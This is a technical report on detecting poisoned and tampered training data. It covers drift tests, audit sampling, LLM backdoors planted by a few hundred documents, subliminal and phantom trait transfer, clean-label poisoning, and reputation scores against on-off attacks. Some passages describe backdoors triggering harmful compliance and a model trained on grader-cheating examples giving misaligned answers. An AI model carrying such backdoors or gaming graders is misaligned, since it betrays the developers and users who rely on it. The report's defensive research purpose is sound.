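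*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) addresses attackers who fake drift to make a model adapt to false data. Its detector also relies on reconstruction errors, but it gives less weight to extreme examples while learning and can ignore inputs that look corrupted. Korycki and Krawczyk tested it on 12 data streams against five established detectors. In one set of tests they flipped 5% to 25% of the labels at random, and in another they inserted 10 to 100 short runs of artificial data. Their detector ranked first on every stream in both sets.

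Korycki and Krawczyk didn't test slow poisoning, and their design may be poorly suited to it. They assume that real drift becomes more common as a stream continues, while attacks come and go and affect only a small part of the data. A patient attacker's false labels also become more common over time, so they would look like real drift.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines attackers who have to get past two models. One classifies files as malicious or harmless. The other measures how much each file differs from the training data, and analysts inspect the 500 most unusual files in a month's collection. An attack succeeds only if the classifier classifies a malicious file as harmless and the analysts don't inspect it.

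The simulated attackers used clean-label poisoning to create a backdoor. Against the classifier alone, they succeeded 74% to 100% of the time, and adding more poisoned files generally helped or made little difference. Against the classifier and drift detector together, adding more could make the attack less successful. Some of the drift detectors used autoencoders, which can only reconstruct different files if they encode them differently. When there were many poisoned files, there was little room left near the typical harmless file, so files with the trigger were encoded further away and looked more unusual. In one test with a small autoencoder, their average distance from the typical harmless file doubled as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000, but it hardly changed with a larger autoencoder and the same data.

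A second detector can therefore work against an attacker who adds too much poison. It may not help against a slow attacker, who adds little at a time. The study didn't test a gradual attack, since it covered a single round of retraining in which all the added files were poisoned. Using drift to choose training data also carries a risk. The developer in the study retrained on the files that differed most from the old ones, which gave the attacker a way to get poisoned files into the training set.

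### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

Tests show only that particular attacks failed. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates certificates, which are upper limits on the harm any attacker can do within stated rules. The attacker in this analysis sees the model after every update and chooses the next false example accordingly. The certificate limits the average harm over the long run, so it applies whether the attacker works slowly or quickly.

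Their simplest example is a model that estimates an average by moving a little towards each new example. The attacker supplies a fixed share of the examples and must keep them within a set distance of the true average. Suppose the attacker always goes to the limit in the same direction. The estimate then settles, on average, at:

shift = attacker's share × permitted distance

In Kloft and Laskov's detector, the permitted range moves with the average. The difference between a moving range and a fixed one matters most when the attacker controls much of the data. An attacker who controls 50% of the data can shift the average by half the permitted distance if the range is fixed, and by the full distance if it moves. At 90%, the shifts are 0.9 and 9 times the permitted distance. A fixed range limits the damage even when every example comes from the attacker, which is the main argument for a fixed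 baseline.

Bose and colleagues also calculated certificates for linear classifiers that distinguish two kinds of image, with 1% to 5% of the training examples poisoned. They attacked the classifiers in three ways, including by flipping labels, and the harm never exceeded the certified limit. In another test, on ratings of chatbot responses, the training settings strongly affected the model's vulnerability. The certificates can guide the choice of settings, but settings that limit an attacker's influence may also make the model less accurate on honest data.

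The method doesn't yet extend to large neural networks. It also assumes that the honest data always comes from the same distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover periods when honest sources are changing too.

### Defences and their costs

A fixed baseline eventually needs updating. If the developer replaces it with last month's data, a year of slow tampering becomes part of the new baseline. Relabelling a sample of that data first prevents this, but confirming that a source isn't flipping 5% of its labels takes about 1,500 checks, or 15 weeks of the normal checking budget.

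The direction of the drift can show which labels to check. If a source's share of "yes" labels has fallen by five points, any flipped labels that caused the fall are now "no" labels. An independent labeller agrees with about 76% of the source's "no" labels if it is flipping labels this way, compared with 82% if it is honest. Checking only the "no" labels reduces the number of checks from 1,500 to about 460.

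A test that uses many weeks of data can look for a trend instead of comparing individual weeks. For the example source that changes one more label each week, a straight line fitted to the first 30 weeks has a slope about three standard deviations from zero. A single week doesn't stand out that clearly against a fixed baseline until week 50. Fitting a line also works if the tampering began before the developer started keeping records, as long as the tampering is still increasing. Once it levels off, the trend disappears from recent data.

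Limiting each source's share of the data reduces the harm that any one source can do, even if nobody detects it. When a few vendors supply most of the labels, however, the limit can force the developer to discard many of them. Reducing a vendor's share from 40% of the data to 5%, for example, would mean discarding 92% of its labels. The limit should also apply within each topic, since a source that supplies 5% of all labels may supply most of those on a rare subject. An attacker with several accounts can still exceed the limit in total while keeping each account below it.

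Delayed acceptance means holding new data before training on it. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing examples, perhaps for 24 hours, until there are enough to measure the false-alarm rate reliably. If too many legitimate examples trigger alarms, the developer stops updating the baseline. The NSA recommends a similar precaution for sites such as Wikipedia, which could freeze edits long enough to review them before taking a snapshot. It warns that reviewers may still miss subtle changes.

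A delay works best against fast attackers. The adjusted CUSUM detects a five-point shift after about a week and a half on average, so a two-week hold would usually keep all the false labels out of training. A one-point shift takes 22 weeks to detect, and by then about 200 of the 220 false labels would have passed through the two-week hold. Holding everything for 22 weeks would stop most of them, but the model would always be learning from five-month-old data.

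Developers therefore also need to be able to re-audit old batches. The record of changes that the NSA recommends lets a developer recover exactly what each source supplied and when. CUSUM helps narrow the search, because the last time its running total was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began. The developer can relabel samples from before and after that date and remove the corrupt batches. The checkers need the instructions that applied at the time, or honest labels from before a rule change will look wrong. If a model has already learned from the corrupt batches, the developer may have to retrain it.

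### How honest drift hides slow tampering

Honest sources change, which makes all these defences much weaker. The alarm threshold has to allow for some movement, and an attacker can keep changes to a source within that allowance.

Suppose an honest source's underlying share of "yes" labels moves up or down at random each week, in addition to the chance variation in its sample. Random steps partly cancel out, so after 100 weeks the share has typically moved ten times as far as in one week. An attacker who moves the share by the same amount in the same direction each week moves it 100 times as far as in one week, and eventually stands out if the honest steps are small. The table shows when the source that changes one more label each week stands out against a fixed ten-week baseline.

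| Typical honest change per week | Time until the source is three standard deviations off | Labels changed by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 weeks | 1,275 |
| 0.2 points | 71 weeks | 2,600 |
| 0.5 points | 4.5 years | 28,000 |
| 1 point | Never | All its "yes" labels |

In the last row, the source would run out of "yes" labels to change before the gap became large enough. Checking more labels from the same weeks wouldn't help.

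The developer can compare sources with their peers to see how much drift usually differs among honest sources, and use that to set the threshold. But some honest changes affect only one source and may be steady rather than random. For example, a vendor that gradually replaces experienced staff with stricter newcomers could produce the same slow decline in "yes" labels as an attacker.

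## Tampering that both signals miss

False labels that an attacker adds slowly still accumulate, so a developer who compares labels against a fixed baseline may eventually notice them. Other tampering barely changes the agreement rate or the mix of labels, however long the developer waits. It may affect only a handful of items, be confined to one rare class, or use only correct labels.

### A few hundred documents

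In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents can create a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Half of the models learned from about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the others from half or twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and ran every combination three times.

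The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, further training that adapts a trained model to a task. Their backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate.

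Gibberish is easy to notice, and a simple filter would probably remove documents full of it. The researchers didn't test whether more complex behaviour takes more documents, or whether a backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. When they continued training on clean text alone, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how much of a milder effect, a preference planted through public discussions, survived when the researchers later trained the models to follow instructions. Poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens raised the rate at which a model with 65 million parameters gave the favoured answer from 55.3% to 73.9%. About 40% of that increase survived the instruction training. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than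 15% survived. All three models are very small by current standards.

Placing data in a training set can be cheap. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined, with older datasets generally more exposed. They knew of no real attack on such a dataset.

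### What a 10% audit can find

The weekly checks in the running example cover 10% of each source's labels, so each altered item has a 90% chance of escaping them. For k altered items:

chance that the audit includes none of them ≈ 0.9^k

Inspectors may see an altered item without recognising it. The last column of the table assumes that they recognise 14% of the altered items they see, roughly the rate in the study where professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with correct labels.

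| Altered items | Audit includes none | Audit includes at most one | Inspectors recognise none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 87% |
| 20 | 12% | 39% | 75% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 3% | 49% |
| 250 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 3% |

Flipped labels are also hard to recognise because they look like ordinary mistakes. If a source flips ten correct labels, about one will be in the sample. The checkers already disagree with an honest source on 18 items out of 100, and the flipped label raises that to about 19. Around nine of those 19 disagreements are over the source's honest errors.

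Nobody audits 10% of the text used to train a large language model. A developer would have to sample about 0.28% of the text to have an even chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents. For the 13-billion-parameter models, that is about 720 million tokens, which would take one person about 18 years to read full-time at 250 words a minute.

Drift detection may also miss the 250 documents if they come from 250 different websites, because no single source's output changes much. If they all come from one small website, the change could be obvious.

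### Flips concentrated on one class

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a model to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks less than 3%. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as "car", the model classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

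Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because of a simple limit:

largest possible fall in overall accuracy = share of the data in the targeted class

Even if the model misclassified every truck, its accuracy would fall by less than three percentage points.

The 48 flips were 0.5% of all the recordings, but about 26% of the 182 or so truck recordings used for training. The same number of flips would probably do much less harm to a larger class. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. One test reportedly flipped 192 truck labels, but the training data contained only about 182. And if overall accuracy didn't change at all, either the original model was bad at recognising trucks or the tampered one got better at recognising other vehicles.

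As Dahme points out, measuring accuracy separately for each class would expose the failure, provided the test labels are correct. Finding the false labels in the training data is harder. A developer who rechecked every recording labelled "truck" would find nothing wrong, because the altered recordings are now labelled "car" and make up less than 1% of the thousands with that label.

Counting each label could still reveal the change. The number of "truck" labels falls from 182 to 134, a drop of about 3.6 standard deviations, which would stand out if the developer has an earlier baseline for the same junctions. If the attacker also relabelled 48 cars as trucks, the count would stay the same.

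### Auditing by topic

In the running example, random checks take about seven years to catch a source that flips ten labels a week. If all ten flips fall on one topic, the developer can catch the source sooner by testing each topic separately. The developer doesn't know which topic is affected, so it divides its checks equally among the topics. It also makes each test stricter, to keep the chance of any false alarm for an honest source at 1%. The table shows how many checks it needs to catch the source 80% of the time.

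| Number of topics | Labels flipped on the affected topic | Checks across all topics | Time at 100 checks a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 36,000 | 360 weeks |
| 5 | 5% | 10,000 | 100 weeks |
| 10 | 10% | 5,900 | 59 weeks |
| 20 | 20% | 3,300 | 33 weeks |

Checking in two rounds takes fewer checks. The developer could check 70 items on each of 20 topics, then another 150 on any topic where agreement looks low. If the first round flags an untampered topic 10% of the time, the total comes to about 1,800 checks, or 18 weeks.

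That is still a lot of work for one source, and someone has to sort the items into topics first. The topics also have to match the attacker's target. If the false labels all concern one company, and mentions of that company are spread over 20 topics, each topic averages half a flip a week and the advantage disappears.

### Flipped preferences

Tampering with preference labels is harder to recognise, because honest people often disagree about which of two chatbot responses is better. Kusaka and colleagues took an existing attack that makes a chatbot's answers longer by flipping 5% of the preference labels, and calculated how many of those flips were unnecessary.

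On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the attack needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, or about 5,600 to 6,400 instead of 8,000. The answers still grew longer, but by less than before. The reduction in flips was 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, and there was none on a dataset of 3,820. According to the paper's theory, the reduction is greatest when a dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features for judging responses. Many different sets of flips then have the same effect, and the attacker can choose the smallest.

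These attacks still require thousands of false labels. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) flipped far fewer in small tests, 7 of 50 comparisons in one and 10 of 401 in another. But they chose targets they knew could be reached with that many flips. The tests show that an attacker can work out which labels to flip, but they don't show how many flips a typical target requires.

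Their theory also gives developers a minimum. In the simple models they studied, flipping a label pushes training in a fixed direction by a fixed amount, which is never more than 2β. Here β is a training setting that controls the strength of each comparison. It follows that:

number of flips ≥ push needed to reach the attacker's target / 2β

If the comparisons all push in different directions, the attacker needs more flips than this. For a given target, a developer can sometimes prove that no attack with a certain number of flips will succeed. These guarantees apply to log-linear models, which are much simpler than a full language model.

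How strongly a comparison can push the model doesn't depend on which response the labeller preferred, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues used this to make training more robust. One version of their defence drops the comparisons with the largest potential effect, and another gives them less weight.

They tested it on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, a deliberately extreme case. They then measured how far the resulting model departed from one trained on the original labels. When the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons, dropping them reduced the departure from 0.155 to 0.018, and giving them less weight reduced it to 0.064.

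The defence helped much less against an attacker with a specific target. A standard penalty for moving far from the starting model left a departure of 0.130, and adding either version of the defence reduced that by only 5% to 9%.

The developer must also guess the maximum number of flips. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the defence discards more honest data. When the attacker flips fewer labels, losing honest data can do more harm than the attack, so this defence is poorly suited to small-scale tampering.

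### Correct labels with harmful effects

Relabelling can't reveal clean-label poisoning. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the poisoned examples also look harmless when a developer tests them on their own.

Two small language models were trained on requests to name a bird. In 600 examples, the user was called Michael and the answer was an outdated bird name from an 1838 book. Anyone who checked the answers against the book would have accepted them. After training on these examples alone, the models answered Michael's general questions as a 19th-century person would at most 10% of the time.

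The researchers then added 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in the other, while other users rarely received such answers.

Clarke and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In the 600 examples, the bird task and the name Michael always occur together, so either one predicts the old-fashioned style equally well. The clean examples contain the bird task without Michael or the old names, so Michael becomes the best predictor of the style.

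They found a similar effect when the examples showed a model cheating on its tasks under an instruction to do whatever passes the grader. With 80% clean data, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that instruction 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% with no clean data. Under a normal instruction, the rate didn't change.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard answers that contain anything other than numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite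 animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can pass to the student too.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. It almost vanished when they trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. This suggests that developers are most at risk when they train a model on the output of another model built from the same base.

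Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even then. It appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training and in 13% when there was no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. They couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the original researchers had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its method.

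A related technique works between different model families. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) had a teacher model write short answers to ordinary requests, such as converting a temperature, while instructed to favour a particular person, country or religion. The researchers then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the favoured subject. After training on one such dataset written by Google's Gemma 3, a Llama model named Ronald Reagan in 74% of its answers to questions about its favourites, and a Qwen model did so in 96%. Models trained on clean versions of the data never named him.

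None of the 11 data-level defences tested reliably stopped the attack. One used a language model given an exact description of the attack, and another rewrote every answer. A classifier trained on known poisoned answers identified the right category only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Over thousands of answers, that small advantage might be enough to show that a batch differs from a clean one, but the developer still wouldn't know which answers to remove.

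These studies also disagree about whether diluting poisoned data makes it safer. Souly and colleagues found that the effect depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Draganov and colleagues found that the share mattered more, since 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 out of 10,000, which is also 40%. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 poisoned number lists had no effect until the researchers added clean ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a source is harmless because it supplies only a small part of the data.

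### Checks that cover these gaps

Provenance records show where each item came from and who changed it. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets and recommended hash checks, which six adopted. These checks also reject images that someone has only resized or cropped, so they discard some good data. Dahme proposes a signed record that covers each item's content and label together, which would expose any label changed after signing.

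For data written by a model, the record should also list the model, its base model and the instructions it received. A developer can then avoid training on output from an untrusted model related to its own, though Draganov and colleagues' results suggest that output from unrelated models can be risky too.

Inspecting examples by content means checking what they have in common as well as whether each label is right. A developer could train a model on the other sources and look for recordings labelled "car" that it identifies as trucks. Software can also search a whole dataset for rare phrases that recur in unrelated documents, which is far more practical than looking for one of 250 documents in a random sample. This search would be less useful if the trigger were as common as the name Michael.

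Tests of the trained model can catch harm that nobody noticed in the data. Measuring accuracy for each class would reveal the misidentified trucks, but a backdoor stays hidden unless the test includes its trigger. Draganov and colleagues also asked the trained model directly about its favourite things and had another model question it. These audits sometimes detected the attack, but did worse when the behaviour depended on a password.

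To find out which source is responsible, a developer can train comparison models on different parts of the data. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest leaving one source out of the full mixture each time, since a model trained on the suspect source alone may behave normally. With 20 sources this takes 21 training runs, including one on the full mixture, so most developers could do it only with small models. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents worked on models of every size they tested, so small models are a reasonable substitute for large ones when testing for that kind of backdoor. The developer still needs a test prompt that triggers it.

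## Combining the signals into one integrity score

Agreement checks, drift tests and discrepancies give a developer several results for each source every week. An integrity score combines them into one number per source, so the developer can rank all 20 sources and apply the same rules to each. To build the score, the developer puts the signals on a common scale, combines them, sets thresholds and decides what to do when a source crosses each one. Corruption that changes none of the signals, such as some clean-label poisoning, doesn't change the score either.

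### Putting the signals on one scale

An agreement rate of 74% and a five-point fall in "yes" labels can't be compared directly. One solution is to convert each result into a p-value, the probability that an honest source would produce something at least as unusual by chance. An honest source gets a p-value of 0.04 or lower in 4% of weeks. This doesn't mean that a source with a p-value of 0.04 has a 4% chance of being honest.

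Another option is to score each component from 0 to 1, with higher scores for work that looks more honest. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) suggests percentiles within a community as one such scale. A percentile is easy to read, but it depends on the other sources, so a tampering source looks average if half of them tamper.

A third option is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result from a tampering source divided by its probability from an honest one. In the running example, a source that flips 100 correct labels a week gets 74 matches or fewer in 54% of weeks, and an honest source does so in 3%, so the ratio is about 18. It is only about 7 for a source that flips 50 labels, so the developer has to assume an attack size before calculating it.

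### Averages, geometric means and minimums

Suppose a source has five component scores, four of 0.98 and one of 0.10. The plain average is 0.80, the same as for a source that scores 0.80 on everything.

| Component scores | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Five at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Four at 0.98, one at 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

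The developer computes the geometric mean by multiplying the five scores and taking the fifth root. One very low score reduces the mean sharply, but less so as the number of components grows. With 19 components at 0.98 and one at 0.10, the geometric mean is 0.87.

The minimum always reflects the worst component, but it penalises honest sources for bad luck. If the components are independent percentiles, an honest source scores below 0.10 on a given component in 10% of weeks, and on at least one of five in 41%. Prost found a similar trade-off in simulations of an open publishing network. Under the minimum, fake accounts, collusion and floods of generated papers lost rank once attackers used them on more than a small scale, but the ranking of honest accounts matched the quality of their work less closely.

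### Combining p-values

Fisher's method combines p-values from independent tests. For two of them:

k = first p-value × second p-value

combined p-value = k × (1 − ln k)

Suppose an agreement check gives a p-value of 0.04 and a drift test gives 0.06. Their product k is 0.0024, and the combined p-value is 0.0024 × 7.03 = 0.017, which is stronger evidence than either test alone.

A p-value of 0.017 isn't low enough for an alarm when the developer tests 20 sources. Even if all of them were honest, at least one would have a p-value that low in about 29% of weeks. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the Bonferroni correction sets the alarm threshold at 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025.

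Fisher's method also overstates the evidence when signals are positively correlated. Two drift tests on the same labels, for example, may measure nearly the same thing. If the second p-value always equaled the first, an honest source would get a combined p-value of 0.0025 or lower in about 1.6% of weeks, over six times as often as it should.

Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, offer an alternative that tolerates such dependence:

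T = weighted average of tan((0.5 − p) × π)

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

The tangent turns a small p-value into a large number. P-values of 0.04 and 0.06 become 7.9 and 5.2, which average to a T of 6.6 and give a combined p-value of 0.048. If both p-values are 0.04 because they measure the same thing, the combined p-value is also 0.04, so the repetition doesn't strengthen the evidence. Liu and Xie proved that, under mild assumptions, the result becomes accurate for very small p-values however the signals depend on each other. Long, Li and colleagues later showed in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (2021) that weaker assumptions are enough. Miao and colleagues use this rule to combine the results of the five prompts in their language-model audit.

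The next table applies four rules to the same pairs of p-values. The corrected minimum is the smaller p-value times two.

| Two p-values | Average | Corrected minimum | Fisher | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.0043 | 0.0020 |

At an alarm threshold of 0.0025, Fisher's method flags only the second pair, while the Cauchy rule and the corrected minimum flag only the third. The Cauchy rule is therefore suited to detecting tampering that shows up strongly in one signal, such as when a source flips equal numbers of labels in both directions, which changes only its agreement rate. Fisher's method is better at combining several weak signals, provided they are independent.

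An attacker could exploit the Cauchy rule because it turns a p-value close to 1 into a large negative number, which can cancel out a p-value close to 0. For example, 0.001 and 0.999 combine to give 0.50. If the agreement test flags only low agreement, a source with unusually high agreement could therefore hide a drift alarm. Two-sided tests prevent this because they also flag unusually high agreement.

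### Allowing for the base rate

None of these p-values is the probability that a source is tampering. That also depends on the base rate, the share of sources that tamper. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds of tampering after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each signal

Suppose 1 source in 100 is tampering, so the odds are 1 to 99. Two independent signals with likelihood ratios of 5 and 4 multiply the odds by 20, to 20 to 99, which is a 17% chance of tampering. If a single cause moved both signals, the second may add nothing, and the ratio of 5 alone gives a chance of about 5%.

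The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of tampering. The same two signals would give a 51% chance of tampering if 1 source in 20 tampered, and a 2% chance if 1 in 1,000 did. Developers rarely have enough confirmed cases to estimate this rate well, so it helps to calculate the result for several plausible values.

The possibility of honest changes lowers the probability of tampering further. Suppose that out of 100 sources, one is tampering, five have misread a new guideline and 94 are working normally. If misreading produces the two signals as often as tampering does, the probability of tampering falls to 20 / (20 + 100 + 94) = 9%, and the probability of a misread guideline is 47%. The most useful next step would be to ask the source how it understood the guideline.

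### Setting the threshold

If the score is a probability, the developer can base the threshold on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, use a standard rule for this:

block if probability of tampering ≥ 1 / (1 + cost ratio)

The cost ratio is the harm from missing a tampering source divided by the harm from blocking an honest one. With a ratio of 5, the threshold is 16.7%, so the source with a 17% chance of tampering is just over it. With a ratio of 20, the threshold is 4.8%.

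A third choice is to investigate by relabelling the data. Let the loss from one wrongful block be 1 and the loss from a missed attack be 20. For the source with a 17% chance of tampering, accepting the data has an expected loss of 0.17 × 20 = 3.4, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.83. If relabelling has a loss of 0.1 and reliably gives the right answer, investigating is the best choice for any probability of tampering between 0.5% and 90%.

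The threshold needs to be rechecked over time, because a score can still rank sources well after its threshold has stopped working. Kumar and Sahaym showed this with filters that check documents a chatbot fetches to answer a user's question. They didn't study training data, but the same problem can affect any score. Their own filter caught every poisoned medical document in one set. When they padded those documents to a normal length with shuffled words, the filter still usually rated poisoned documents as more suspicious than clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of them at its original threshold. It had learned to treat short documents as suspicious, so the padding lowered the poisoned documents' scores. Resetting the threshold to block 5% of clean documents reduced the share missed to 32.1%.

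Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of such filters, and 12 of them gave no false-alarm rate at the threshold the filter would use in practice.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) shows how much the choice of threshold matters when auditing training labels. In one test, attackers had relabelled images of trucks as deer. With a fixed threshold, one detector flagged only 61 images and found 4% of the false labels. With a threshold based on 1,000 trusted images, it found 99%, but it flagged 3,661 images, and more than half of those had correct labels. With a third threshold, calculated only from the spread of the scores, it found 88% and flagged 1,405 images.

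### Scores that remember

A weekly score ignores a source's record, which could help to distinguish one unlucky week from a pattern. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to include it:

score = (good results + 1) / (good results + bad results + 2)

A new source starts with a score of 0.5. Suppose a source delivers ten batches of labels a week and the developer audits each one as a pass or a fail. After 50 weeks without a failure, the source has passed 500 audits and its score is 0.998. If it then fails every audit for two weeks, its score falls to 501 / 522 = 0.96. The score would reach 0.66 only after about 257 consecutive failures.

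The score falls so slowly because the model behind it assumes that a source's chance of a good result never changes, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out. An attacker who does honest work first and tampers later breaks that assumption.

Jøsang and Ismail's solution is a forgetting factor. Before adding each new result, the developer multiplies the old totals by a number slightly below 1:

new total = 0.98 × old total + latest result

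An audit from 50 audits ago then counts for about a third as much as the latest one. After the same 500 good audits and 20 bad ones, the score is 0.66 instead of 0.96. But old failures lose weight just as quickly as old successes, so the score is back at 0.96 after about 135 more good audits, or less than 14 weeks.

A single number also doesn't show how much evidence there is. A new source with one good audit scores 0.67, almost the same as the established source that has just failed 20 in a row. Prost therefore recommends recording confidence separately, for example with this measure:

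uncertainty = 2 / (good results + bad results + 2)

It is 0.67 for the new source and 0.04 for the established one, even after forgetting. The new source needs more audits, and the established one needs an investigation.

### On-off attacks

In an on-off attack, a source alternates between honest work and tampering so that its score recovers between attacks. Jøsang and Ismail describe an early case on eBay, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by rating each other. Sirur and Muller (2019), in *The Reputation Lag Attack*, studied attackers who exploit the delay before a reputation reflects their behaviour. They proved that if reputations never fade, the worst-case attacker cooperates first, then waits, then behaves badly.

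An integrity score can count failures more heavily than successes. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) compared several weightings in simulations where competing AI agents could report each other for breaking the rules. Each agent's score depended on how many of its reports proved valid. With equal weights, an agent could mix valid and false reports indefinitely and keep some influence. Counting each false report three times lowered the score, but the score of an agent whose reports were half false still levelled off at 0.25. Ye and Steinhardt then penalized each false report more than the last, so that such an agent's score keeps falling.

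The table applies these rules to a source that starts with 500 good audits. In the last row, the first failure counts as three, the second as six, the third as nine and so on.

| Rule | Score after 20 failures | Failures in a row that take it below 0.90 | Good audits to return to 0.90 after 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results count equally | 0.96 | 55 | None, it is still above 0.90 |
| Forgetting at 0.98 per audit | 0.66 | 5 | About 70 |
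| Each failure counts three times | 0.89 | 19 | 48 |
| Each failure counts more than the last | 0.44 | 6 | About 5,200 |

Under escalating penalties, an on-off attacker loses a lot of trust, but so does an honest source that stays for a long time. If a source fails 1% of its audits through ordinary error, its score would drop below 0.90 at about its 700th audit. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) proposes a compromise for wireless sensor networks. The scheme lets a sensor regain trust, but is meant to distinguish temporary errors from disguised malice.

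Harsh penalties also encourage a source to leave and return under a new name. The source in the last row of the table has a score of 0.44, so it could raise its score by opening a new account, which starts at 0.5. Prost argues that a new identity should always be worth less than a damaged one. This requires a low starting score and some barrier to joining, such as identity checks on vendors.

Another response is to cap the influence of reputation. Kumar and Sahaym let a source's record multiply the odds of tampering by between 0.25 and 20. For the source with odds of 20 to 99, even a perfect record would only reduce the chance of tampering from 17% to 5%, while a terrible one would raise it to 80%. The developer can also limit how much data any source supplies, however good its score.

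Finally, the developer should keep checking every source at random, at or above a minimum rate, so that a source gains nothing by waiting until it is trusted to attack. Checking trusted sources less often frees effort for new ones, but it delays detection. If the developer cuts a trusted source's checks from 100 a week to 20 and the source then starts to flip 10% of its labels, catching it takes about 19 weeks instead of four. The source could also time its attack for the week after its checks are cut.

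### Published scores

There seems to be no established integrity score for training-data sources, although several related scores each cover only part of the task. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) surveys trust and reputation systems and finds none dedicated to data sharing. Existing systems, such as those for networks of vehicles or household devices, mostly score how participants behave and overlook the quality of the data they share. *AI Integrity* (2026) still lists important open problems in auditing training data.

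*Verify your Labels! Trustworthy Predictions and Datasets via Confidence Scores* (Krauß, Stang and Dmitrienko, 2024) describes LabelTrust, a system that scores individual labels. It trains a neural network to judge whether two items belong to the same class, then compares each new item with verified examples of the class its label claims. It needed between 2 and 35 verified examples per class and detected four kinds of poisoning attack. An expert can review the items with low scores. To score a whole source, the share of its items below a threshold would probably be more useful than their average score, because a few very low scores would barely change an average that includes thousands of good ones.

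*PaTAS* (2025) assigns degrees of trust, distrust and uncertainty to whole datasets, single items or features, and carries them through to a model's answers. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers poisoned the images of one digit. The poisoned digit's trust score was 0.49, compared with 0.90 for a clean digit, even when the altered patch covered almost the entire image. This shows that the score can reflect poisoning in a small image dataset, but not that it can rank vendors.

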